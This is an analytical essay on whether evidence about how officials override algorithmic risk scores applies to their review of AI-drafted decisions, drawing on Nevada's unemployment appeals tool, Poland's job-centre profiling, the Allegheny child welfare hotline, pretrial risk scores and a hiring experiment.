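# Reviewing a risk score and reviewing an AI-drafted decision: whether evidence about overrides carries over

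## What a reviewer does with a score and with a draft

Public bodies have used statistical models to inform decisions about individuals for decades. These models usually produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a missed court date or a fraudulent benefit claim. An official sees the score but still has to decide the case and write the decision. Large language models can now produce an AI-drafted decision, the complete text of a ruling with an outcome and reasons. An official then signs, edits or replaces the draft.

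Risk scores and AI-drafted decisions both depend on a reviewer, the official who must check the tool's output and is responsible for the decision. Researchers have studied for years how reviewers treat risk scores, especially how often they override them, meaning they depart from the outcome the tool indicated. There is much less evidence on drafts, and no known study compares the two formats on the same cases. Predicting how officials will handle drafts therefore requires deciding how much of the evidence on scores applies. Some people expect officials to treat a draft much as they treat a score. Others think a finished text is harder to review, and still others think it is easier because the reasons are written out and can be checked.

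### The two tasks, step by step

In an invented case, a warehouse worker quit after her employer moved her to night shifts. The agency refused her unemployment benefit, and she appealed. The legal question is whether she had good cause to leave.

Suppose first that the official deciding the appeal has a risk score. A model has compared the recorded features of the worker's claim with past claims and estimated an 80 percent likelihood that the worker is ineligible. The official reads the score and the file, in either order, and weighs the score against the evidence in the file, such as a doctor's letter about the worker's sleep disorder. After she decides, she writes reasons that state what happened, which rule applies, and why the facts do or do not meet it. The score supplies none of that wording, so even an official who intends to follow it has to find facts in the file that support the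 outcome. A careless official can get through this step with stock paragraphs, so writing reasons doesn't guarantee a careful review, but it does put some work between reading the score and issuing the decision.

Now suppose the official has a two-page draft that the model produced from the file. The draft finds that the worker left voluntarily, quotes the rule on good cause, explains why a change of shift does not meet it, and dismisses the appeal. The official checks whether the stated facts are in the file, whether the quoted rule is current and governs this kind of case, and whether the conclusion follows. She also checks whether the draft leaves anything out. If the doctor's letter were missing, for example, nothing in the text would point to it. She can then sign the draft as it stands, change some of it, or discard it and write her own.

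A draft changes the order of the official's work as well as the amount. An official given a score decides on an outcome and then writes the reasons, whereas one given a draft receives both before forming her own judgement. Agreeing with the draft takes a signature, while disagreeing usually takes some writing. Whether that difference pushes officials towards agreement is disputed.

Either tool might sway the official through automation bias or anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and contrary information too little. An official who trusts the 80 percent over the doctor's letter because a computer produced the figure shows automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of a first number, answer or text on the judgement that follows it. It can happen without a machine, since a junior colleague's draft or a figure mentioned in passing can also anchor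 a judge. The distinction matters in practice because a warning that computers make mistakes might weaken automation bias but leave anchoring untouched, while asking officials to note their own view before they see the output is aimed mainly at anchoring.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada has planned the second task, reviewing an AI-drafted decision, publicly and in some detail. Its Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) handles disputes over unemployment benefits. Under the established process, when a person appeals, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written decision within 30 days.

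The pandemic overwhelmed this system. Claims rose from a normal 20,000 a week to 200,000, as Route Fifty reported in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (May 2025), and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000. DETR began working with Google in September 2023, and the state's Board of Examiners (the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state) approved a contract in August 2024. In the contract summary, included in the board's *Public Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2024), DETR cited the backlog and a shortage of appeals staff as reasons for the purchase. The contract was with Carahsoft, a technology reseller, and was capped at $1,025,750, all of it federal money. That equals four quarters of development at $229,937.50 a quarter and support at $26,500 a quarter.

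The referee holds the hearing by video, and software transcribes it. The transcript and the evidence go to a Google model, which DETR planned to set up for "retrieval-augmented generation". In this method, the system first looks up relevant passages in a database, here Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and the model then uses them to write its answer. The model recommends a ruling and analyzes whether the state should approve, deny or modify the claim. A referee then reviews the recommendation. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (September 2024), a referee who agrees signs and issues the decision. If the referee disagrees, they revise the document and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

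Investigating every disagreement could help researchers, because it leaves the agency with a record of overrides. It also means that a referee who disagrees with a draft sets off an inquiry, while signing it closes the case. DETR has not presented the inquiry as a check on referees, and it may serve only to improve the model, but a referee in a hurry could still notice the difference.

The Nevada design is a limited guide to others because the referee was at the hearing. Carl Stanfield, who runs information technology at DETR, relied on this when he told Route Fifty that referees "know what they're looking for" when they check a draft. A referee who has listened to the warehouse worker for an hour probably has a view of the case before she sees the draft, so the model's answer may not be the first she considers. An official who sees only the file and the draft lacks that protection. But Stanfield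 says a hearing can last up to five hours, and a referee's memory of who said what in the second hour is a weak check on a fluent summary of it.

A missed error can also be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that on questions of fact a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the decision, the court may have no power to correct it.

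### The 90 percent threshold

The contract required a 90 percent success rate, The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A decision counted as a success if state workers deemed it correct. The state wanted the true rate to be somewhat higher. DETR tested the tool on old appeals, so its staff at least had an earlier human ruling to compare with each draft.

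The figure needs careful reading because it measures how often employees of the agency buying the system agree with the drafts. If they read the draft before forming a view of the old case, anchoring could raise the success rate without any improvement in the drafts. If they simply compared outcomes with the old rulings, the rate would be more reliable, but it would treat any mistake in an old ruling as the correct answer. It is unclear from the public description of the threshold which they did, or whether a draft with the right outcome but a wrong legal citation counts as correct.

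The contract threshold also measures only the model's errors, not how many of them the referees catch. A system that only just meets it produces up to 100 wrong rulings in every 1,000, and any that the referees miss reach claimants.

Testing showed that the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. Christopher Sewell, DETR's director, told The Nevada Independent that the agency had fixed both problems, and that getting accurate rulings out of the system had taken much longer than it expected. A wrong citation appears in the draft, where the referee can check it against the law. But if the tool misses information in a document, the referee will catch the omission only if she remembers the document or goes back to the file.

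The cost has since grown. The Nevada Independent put the total at $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million.

It is unclear whether referees already use the tool on live appeals. Stanfield spoke of it in the present tense in May 2025. Nevada DETR's entry for a state technology award, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), also uses the present tense and claims that decision times had fallen by up to 75 percent. But a later report in The Nevada Independent, from March 2026, says DETR was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start "in the coming weeks". The date comes from Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), which carries the same text, credited to the Associated Press and dated 10 March. *Wrong answers, faster*, an undated opinion column in The Nevada Independent by Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant,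 says the tool has already been rolled out but gives no starting date.

The March 2026 report deserves the most weight because it is later than the two 2025 accounts and includes the director's explanation of the delay. On that reading, the latest confirmable status is an imminent launch, and the savings DETR claimed in 2025 probably come from tests or a limited trial. None of these accounts includes a count of how often referees signed, edited or replaced a draft, so the Nevada case illustrates the task but doesn't yet provide evidence of how people perform it.

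### How long the work takes

DETR has given several sets of times. The earliest appeared in June 2024 in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*.

| Reported | Model drafts | Referee checks | Same work without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, The Nevada Independent | within 5 minutes | no figure | 3 hours on average |
| May 2025, Route Fifty | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | 15 minutes to a day |
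| March 2026, The Nevada Independent | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | 10 minutes to several hours |

On the 2026 figures, a case takes 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, including five minutes for the draft and 10 to 30 for the review. A very simple appeal that a referee could finish alone in 10 minutes therefore takes five to 25 minutes longer with the tool. An appeal that would have taken three hours takes at most 35 minutes, a saving of at least four fifths. Even with the slowest review, the tool saves time on any case that would take more than 35 minutes without it.

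Driscoll argues in a column that the gain shrinks to almost nothing on simple cases. That is about right for staff time, because the referee can do something else during the five minutes in which the model drafts, so she spends 10 minutes on the simplest case with or without the tool. For elapsed time the claim is, if anything, generous to DETR, since the same case takes 15 minutes with the tool and 10 without. The total saving depends on the mix of cases. If three hours is still the average, hard appeals account for most of the hours, and the agency could save a great deal of time overall while saving none on easy cases.

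All of this assumes that the agency's numbers are accurate, and the most doubtful is the checking time. The agency put it at three to five minutes in 2025 and at 10 to 30 minutes in 2026. Neither range separates drafts that a referee signs from drafts that she has to rewrite, and rewriting a ruling in a complex case could well take longer than half an hour.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services made the objection most directly, telling Gizmodo that the review saves time only if it is "very cursory". She overstates it somewhat, because the referee spends part of the three hours finding the law and composing the ruling, and a good draft removes much of that work without any loss of care. But the referee also spends part of that time rereading the transcript and exhibits, and nobody can reread the record of a five-hour hearing in 30 minutes. The time saved on a complex case therefore comes partly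 from writing less and partly from skipping some of the record. Only the skipped reading puts the claimant at risk, and DETR's figures do not separate the two.

Meanwhile, the backlog that justified the contract had mostly gone. Sewell put it below 5,000 cases in September 2024, and by March 2026 it had subsided. If the tool launched only after that, referees cleared most of the old cases by hand and would start using it under less pressure than the agency expected when it ordered the tool.

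### Three ways to count what reviewers do

If Nevada or any other agency published a figure on its reviewers, it would most likely be the override rate, the share of all cases in which the reviewer overrides the tool. Computing this rate requires only the tool's output and the final decision, but the rate is easy to misread.

Suppose, for example, that two units each handle 1,000 cases with the same tool, which is wrong in 100 of them. Each case has only two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right output creates an error. Staff in Unit A override 45 wrong outputs and 5 right ones, while staff in Unit B override 5 wrong outputs and 45 right ones.

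| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right outputs overridden | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs left standing | 55 | 95 |
| Final errors | 60 | 140 |

Both units override 50 cases out of 1,000, a rate of 5 percent. Unit A's overrides reduced errors from 100 to 60. Unit B's increased them from 100 to 140, so its claimants would have done better if staff had accepted every output unread. A manager who saw only the override rate would see no difference between the two units.

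The two units differ in their correction rate, the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, which is 45 percent in Unit A and 5 percent in Unit B. This rate takes much more work to measure, because someone has to establish which outputs were wrong, and that person should not see the tool's answer before judging the case. It also leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers make wrong, so a full account must also include the number of final errors.

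A low correction rate also doesn't prove that the tool misled anyone. Unit A let 55 wrong outputs stand, but some of those cases may have been so difficult that staff would have got them wrong unaided. Over-reliance, a narrower term, means accepting a wrong output in a case the same person would have got right without the tool. Measuring it requires comparing aided work with unaided work, which live case records rarely contain.

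For drafts, a third measure is the edit rate, the share in which the reviewer changes any text, whether or not the outcome changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts again have the wrong outcome, and staff edit 600 drafts and correct 30 of the wrong outcomes. The edit rate is 60 percent and the correction rate is 30 percent. If staff reverse no correct outcomes, the override rate is 3 percent and 70 people still receive the wrong decision. An agency could accurately describe that year's work as heavy human involvement in most cases or as almost complete agreement with the drafted outcomes.

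Some of the other 570 edits will be commas and house style. Others may replace a wrong citation or restore a missing fact in a ruling whose outcome was already right, and a claimant who wants to challenge that ruling in court has an interest in accurate reasons. The edit rate includes both kinds. An agency would have to sort the edits by what they changed to learn whether its staff were catching mistakes in the reasoning.

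These measures are hard to carry from one format to the other because overrides and errors are defined differently in each. A draft states an outcome, but a score of 80 percent indicates a refusal only if the agency has set a cut-off or attached a recommended action to each band of scores. Moving the cut-off changes the override rate even if every official decides every case as before. Errors also differ. Researchers often judge a score by what happened afterwards, for instance whether the defendant came to court, though one person falling in the other 20 percent does not by itself make an estimate of 80 percent mistaken. A draft ruling is wrong if it misapplies the law to the evidence on the day the official signs it, whatever happens later.

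An override rate can be calculated for both scores and drafts, although for scores it depends partly on the cut-off. A correction rate can also be calculated for both, but the standard for what counts as an error differs. An edit rate applies only to drafts, because a score has no text to edit. An agency may know that its staff overrode a score in 5 percent of cases, and perhaps which cases. If it is about to give the same staff finished rulings to sign, it needs to know which of these measures, if any, carry over.

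## The view that staff will treat drafts as they treat scores

On one view, nearly everything researchers have learned about how staff review scores should carry over to drafts, because the causes of poor review lie in the reviewer and her workplace, and these stay the same when an agency replaces scores with drafts. An official who trusts computers too much will trust a computer's ruling as readily as she trusted its percentages. Either output can anchor her judgment if she sees it first. Her caseload still limits the time she can give each file. She can also still blame the tool if she follows it and the case goes wrong, but if she overrides it and the case goes wrong, she takes the blame alone.

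Research on automation gives the view some support. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, treat it as well established after four decades of research that people defer more to a system as it improves and their own part in the work shrinks. They add that this affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that researchers have studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems, among other settings. If the tendency persisted across such different equipment, it could well persist when staff review drafts instead of scores.

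People who decide cases also took shortcuts long before they had computers. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment, describes a 1975 study of bail hearings. The judges claimed to weigh the charges and the defendant's record, employment and local ties, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In American trademark cases, federal courts claim to apply tests with up to thirteen factors, but two of the factors seem to decide the outcome. Although a prosecutor's recommendation differs from both a score and a draft ruling, the bail judges seem to have used it much as a hurried official might use either.

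If the view is right, an agency about to introduce drafts could look up how its staff handled scores, find the kinds of case where review failed, and put the same safeguards in place for drafts. This would work only if staff treat scores in a reasonably consistent way. Evidence of that has to come from studies of officials and scores, because general research on automation can't supply it for government. When Zerilli and his co-authors examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in public administration, they were surprised by how little of that literature dealt with automation bias.

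### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a report series on technology and human rights. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 preset answers. It puts 2 percent of the unemployed in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. The third profile was the least favourable, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an article on the reform, describes about a third of the unemployed as shut out of most programmes.

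Poland's rules explain much of its officials' apparent deference to a machine. HIIG reports that the rules made a person's category difficult to change, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the unemployed could not challenge the computer's decision or demand that a human step in. Such a system will produce few overrides whatever its staff think of it. A low override rate would therefore be weak evidence of automation bias, because a clerk who saw that a profile was wrong might still leave it alone.

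A low rate also would not show that the profiles were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) argue in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the tool failed basic methodological standards. They say that the data on the unemployed were unreliable, and that the designers misapplied the psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis.

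The override record could also miss some resistance. Staff conducted the interview and entered the answers, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could in principle pick a different one of the 22 answers before the software calculated anything, and no override would be recorded. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the questions and scoring rules after a dispute with the labour ministry that ended up partly in court. AlgorithmWatch notes that once the rules were public, some unemployed people used them to game the result, and a clerk could have done the same on a claimant's behalf.

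*How context matters (2025)*, an article in the Journal of European Social Policy, uses the Polish system to argue that research on oversight has focused too much on individuals' mental limits. It attributes the way staff supervised the software to policy, the organisation, their professionalism and the technology. This supports the view that format matters little, since three of these four factors could stay the same when the tool changes. But an agency usually writes new override rules for each new tool. For example, Nevada plans to investigate every disagreement between a referee and a draft, and nobody could have predicted that rule from how its referees treated earlier tools.

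### The child welfare hotline

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more freedom, and they used it. A call worker there hears an allegation of neglect or abuse and decides whether to screen the case in, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a score from 1 to 20, which a model computed from administrative records. The score reflected the likelihood that a child would later be placed outside the home or become the subject of another call. If the score for placement reached 18, the software marked the case a "mandatory" screen-in, but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

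The county later found that a fault had been feeding wrong values into the model because database queries had returned zeros for families who did have a history. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but some were badly off. No ethics board would let researchers show staff false scores about real children, so the fault created a rare natural experiment. Using data on 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker saw and the decision the worker made.

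Workers responded to the tool. Before its launch, they had screened in 58 percent of the cases that would have earned the mandatory mark. Afterwards they screened in 71 percent, while the overall share of calls leading to an investigation stayed at around 45 percent. But they screened in only 66 percent of the cases that showed the mark on screen, overriding it in about a third of them even though each override needed a supervisor. Where the fault had produced the mark, they screened in 57 percent. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong mark than marks in general, though most families with a wrong mark were still investigated.

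The results are more striking for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, against about 30 percent of the rest. What investigators later found suggests these were sound decisions, as they opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated families that workers had screened in, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. Workers did not clearly correct scores that were too high outside the top range. Fear of blame may be part of the reason, since a wasted visit is far less serious than a missed child, but the study did not test this.

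These figures don't prove that workers spot errors. A worker who listened to the caller, read the records and gave the score little weight would produce much the same results as one who looked at the score and thought it suspicious. Either way the family was better off, but both workers needed a view of the case that did not come from the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think this independence explains much of the workers' resistance to wrong scores. Workers could open the administrative records themselves, where the correct history still appeared, and they had learned the job before the score existed. The tool also showed only a number, with no explanation. If it had listed the inputs behind the score, workers might have caught the fault, but the researchers suggest they might equally have trusted the list and stopped looking at the original records. A draft ruling summarizes a file much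 more fully than such a list would have. The best field evidence that staff resist wrong outputs may therefore depend partly on the score's format, which makes the evidence harder to apply to drafts.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges also often depart from scores. The strongest study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court. It covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates risks such as a missed court date for people awaiting trial. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. They made both kinds of error, releasing people who went on to reoffend and restricting people who would not have, at rates that did not differ significantly from those of judges without the assessment.

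The 70 percent measures agreement and is weak evidence of influence. In many of those cases, a judge would have reached the recommended decision without seeing the score. Since the error rates barely moved, the score may have changed few decisions, or it may have improved some and worsened others.

Average override rates also don't show whom the overrides help, so two courtrooms with the same rate could be favouring different people. Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool in Virginia that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the pair found that a convict's age, marital status and employment predicted lenient departures from the tool's advice, while black convicts received longer sentences. De-Arteaga and her co-authors report that Albright found two effects in Kentucky that widened the racial gap in detention. Judges in whiter counties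 complied more with a bail score, and judges overrode findings of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was black.

Some overrides improve on the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose work the review also covers, found a subset of judges whose decisions beat the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were much less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor guide to misconduct. The better judges seem to have picked out the more informative facts, which could explain why overrides can cut errors in one office and add to them in another. The sample had only 62 judges, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

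Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and that there is no sign of over-reliance. They also note Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the tool's influence in Virginia shrank over time, whereas growing deference would have increased it. Their evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers few tools, and they did not search the literature exhaustively. Still, a randomized trial in a real court deserves more weight than a general worry that people will approve whatever they are given.

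Interviews with officials outside the courts gave similar results. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked frontline public servants how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, a smaller group ignored it, and few deferred to it. But these are self-reports, and an official may be reluctant to admit doing whatever the tool recommends.

Staff often override scores, so their treatment of scores is no reason to expect them to approve drafts without changes. If the evidence carries over, we should expect frequent overrides of drafts, at least by experienced officials who know the case. But the scores were not very good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge has good reason to override a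 tool like that, but she might not override as freely if the tool were usually right.

### When advice fits a stereotype

Field records rarely show what an official would have decided without the tool, so experiments are better for detecting automation bias itself. One set of experiments gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people give machines special weight, the algorithm's prediction should have attracted more support than the expert's, but it did not.

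The researchers then repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background to look for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. A later round with Dutch civil servants also found no automation bias, but the stereotype effect did not appear. The Netherlands had just had a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits, which may have made officials more cautious.

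These results support the carry-over view in one respect. If people treat a prediction the same way whether it comes from software or an expert, they may be responding to advice in general, and a draft is also advice. However, the experiments compared two sources of the same short prediction, not two formats. They also don't show how much people deferred to advice of any kind, because the comparison would have shown no automation bias even if participants had relied too heavily on both the expert and the algorithm.

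Selective adherence also makes it harder to predict anything from an average. Zerilli and his co-authors found some evidence of a similar habit among bureaucrats, which they call the "just like I thought" phenomenon: accepting an algorithm's recommendation when it confirmed what they already suspected. An official with this habit could override many outputs and still accept nearly every wrong refusal that matched her prejudices. Her prejudices, rather than her override rate, would carry over to drafts, and their effect would depend on whose claims the model tended to refuse.

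### Hiring recommendations from a simulated language model

An experiment on hiring is the nearest step from scores towards language models. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to screen job applicants. Each participant saw a job description and five résumés. Two were from white men and two from men of one other group, which was Asian, Black or Hispanic depending on the version. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate clearly lacked the qualifications and served as an attention check. Participants had four minutes to read everything and choose three people to interview, so anyone who rejected the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

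Participants did this four times, first without recommendations and then with even-handed, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The severely biased recommendations included every candidate from one group and none from the other.

For high-status jobs, the results were as follows.

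| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, participants showed almost no preference. With moderately biased advice they reproduced the bias nearly exactly, and with severely biased advice their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Her results are bleaker than her comment suggests, because people mostly followed the severely biased advice even though its bias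 was about as obvious as bias can be.

Doubting the tool gave limited protection against its bias. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted by about 45 percentage points when severe bias favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs. Prior hiring experience made no detectable difference. The main results showed little sign of selective adherence, because people followed severe bias about as closely when it ran against common stereotypes as when it matched them. In a further exploratory analysis, people who called the recommendations unimportant hardly shifted when severe bias matched the stereotype but shifted a great deal when it did not. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar bias is easier to notice. If so, this pattern is nearly the reverse of what the experiment with the teachers found.

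Participants in this study had little reason not to follow the AI, although the results look like strong evidence of deference and are often cited against the idea that a human in the loop will catch a model's mistakes. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so no individual choice among them was wrong. A participant with four minutes and nothing to separate two good résumés could reasonably use the recommendation as a tie-break. The harm appears only when thousands of these tie-breaks go the same way.

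The simulated system also never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded trials in which a participant chose him. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would reject a plainly bad recommendation, which an agency needs to know about its reviewers. Unlike a tie, the case of a claimant whose ruling rests on an invented fact has a right answer, which an official can find by checking the file.

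The experiment is therefore only partial evidence about how staff will treat drafts. Participants saw which candidates the system favoured but no argument for choosing them. The format was closer to a risk category than to a written decision, although the supposed source was a language model. The result does show that people can follow such a source very closely when they have little reason not to. However, the participants were paid, took part online and made pretend decisions, and Wilson and her co-authors themselves call for work with experienced recruiters.

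### A rate, a direction or a list of causes

The studies don't give a single override rate to carry over from scores to drafts, which would be the simplest way to apply them. If a rate did carry over, an agency whose staff override 5 percent of scores would expect them to override about 5 percent of drafts. Hotline workers overrode 34 percent of mandatory marks, and judges in the randomized trial departed from about 30 percent of recommendations. These figures are close, but the first is a share of high-risk cases only and the second is a share of all recommendations. In a laboratory experiment on bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, people who received algorithmic advice changed their own prediction in only 7 percent of cases. That low figure means the tool had little influence, whereas a low override rate is usually taken to mean that a tool had a lot.

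The evidence doesn't support even the weaker assumption that reviewers generally accept too much, by some unknown amount. Judges showed no over-reliance and hotline workers often went against wrong scores, while the hiring participants followed biased advice almost regardless of its direction. The field studies support, at most, the narrower claim that experienced officials depart from a tool fairly often when they have the power to do so and their own source of information about the case. Nevada's referees, who sit through the hearing, fit that description.

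The evidence for even this narrower claim comes from a particular kind of task. De-Arteaga and her co-authors point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the correct answer. Research on the opposite tendency, ignoring a useful algorithm after seeing it err, has mostly concerned forecasts, where some error is unavoidable. A risk score is a forecast, whereas checking a draft against the file and the law is much more like diagnosis. So the cockpit and clinic studies, where automation bias is a familiar problem, may be a better guide to drafts than the court studies, where it hardly appears.

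If Zerilli and his co-authors are right that people defer more as automation improves, the same official should defer more to a draft that is right nine times out of ten than to a mediocre risk score. The decline that Stevenson and Doleac found in Virginia fits this reading, because judges may have learned how poorly the tool predicted. Experience with a good drafting tool could lead officials to defer more. A defender of the carry-over view can accept this and reply that accuracy is a property of the tool and has nothing to do with format. That is a fair point, but an agency that moves from scores to drafts usually changes both accuracy and format at once, and its old override rate can't be used to separate their effects.

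Automation bias, anchoring, haste, fear of blame, prejudice and the rules for overriding can all affect the review of a draft, as they can the review of a score. An agency would be foolish to ignore any of them because the new tool produces text instead of a score. This list of causes helps an agency decide what to watch, but it doesn't give the size of any effect, and the same causes can produce very different results once a new format changes how the official spends her time.

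Suppose that in 100 appeals like the warehouse worker's, the tool points to the wrong outcome, and a medical letter in the file would reveal the mistake to anyone who read it. An official who is given a score has to find facts for her reasons, so she opens the letter in 80 cases. When she is given a draft that already states the facts, she opens the letter in 40. She corrects the outcome whenever she reads the letter, so her correction rate falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, even though she is equally trusting, rushed and worried about blame in both situations. If the draft instead cited the medical evidence by page number and she looked it up in 90 cases, the rate would rise to 90 percent.

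The numbers are invented, but the argument does not depend on them. A defender of carry-over could correctly answer that reading the file is another cause the two formats share, and that anyone who knew how often officials would open the letter could predict the result in either format. But predicting the result for drafts would then require watching people review drafts. In the score studies, officials received a number, a category or a short recommendation, never a finished ruling with the facts already set out.

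## The views that a draft is harder, or easier, to review than a score

An AI-drafted decision already contains the findings of fact and written reasons that an official working from a score would have to produce. Some people think this makes drafts harder to review, because officials discover that a case isn't what it first seemed by doing that work themselves. Others think drafts are easier to review, because an official can check a written reason against the file but can do little with a bare number. Both groups can accept that haste, misplaced trust and fear of blame affect the review of both tools. They reject the view that evidence about overrides carries over from scores to drafts because they think the format itself also affects review.

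### Why a draft might be harder to review

An official who receives a draft can sign it without reasoning about the case, and the ruling will look the same as one she considered carefully.

Martin (2026), in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment*, calls a version of this problem the First Draft Trap. He teaches law and runs LawDroid, a legal technology company, so he does not oppose the tools themselves. He argues that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has let the draft determine the direction and theory of the work, usually without noticing that there was a choice. In his view, everything the lawyer does afterwards is editing, and even rigorous editing "is not the same as thinking".

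Martin's psychological evidence on this point is thin. He cites Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper on anchoring, in which people watched a wheel stop at a random number, which then influenced their estimates of unrelated quantities. He infers that a draft is an even stronger anchor because it is plausible and reads like a lawyer's own work. He may be right, but the experiment used numbers, so it bears more directly on risk scores than on rulings.

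Martin's example of a senior partner is more persuasive. When a junior lawyer brings in a memo, the partner is valuable because she sees what it leaves out, such as an argument nobody considered. Martin expects lawyers to lose that ability if they always begin by asking for a draft. An official needs the same ability to notice that the warehouse worker's ruling never mentions the doctor's letter. But the example also shows that a skilled person can review finished documents well. If Martin is right, the damage might come slowly, as officials who have never written a ruling replace those who have.

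Hopkins, in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, is more concerned with the people who read the file after the official has signed. He has worked in British public services for more than 17 years, including policing and safeguarding. In his experience, staff usually decide from what somebody has already selected and put in order, rather than from all the available facts. Once a summary is in the file, the next person tends to start there instead of going back to the source.

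Suppose the warehouse worker told the hearing that she thought she had mentioned her sleep disorder to her manager but couldn't remember when. A draft might state that she failed to show she had informed her employer. A referee looking for false statements could reasonably leave that sentence in. If the worker claims benefits again next year, another official may read that sentence as a finding that she never told anyone.

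A score does less of this damage because it adds no account of events to the file. However, a ruling that an official writes herself also enters the file, including any distortions she introduces. Hopkins's argument therefore needs a further claim, that officials let through more distortion in a text they receive than they would introduce in one they write. He supports this claim from experience, without measurements. He also cites Britain's Horizon accounting system and Australia's Robodebt programme, but in both cases officials trusted figures too much, so the cases are equally good evidence that officials can defer to numbers.

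Hopkins's point about corrections is harder to answer. When hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode a score, the records kept both the score and the decision, so researchers could compare them. When a reviewer corrects a draft, there is no record of the correction unless the agency keeps the original. An agency could believe that its tool is reliable while careful staff repeatedly fix its drafts. Hopkins wants agencies to preserve each draft, record who changed what, and log substantive corrections as near misses.

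### Writing reasons and receiving them

Judges say "it won't write" about a result that seemed right until they tried to justify it in an opinion (Oldfather 2008, *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*). In the warehouse case, an official who means to follow the 80 percent score starts writing a paragraph on why the worker had no good reason to leave. When she reaches the medical evidence, she can't honestly explain it away, and she changes her mind. An official who receives the paragraph already written doesn't have to work out that justification herself.

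In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tested part of this idea on serving Chinese judges. Some of them saw material designed to make them dislike a defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than judges who went straight to the decision. In a second experiment, a compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect. In a third, Liu had judges delegate the writing of reasons, much as many judges do with law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced their biases.

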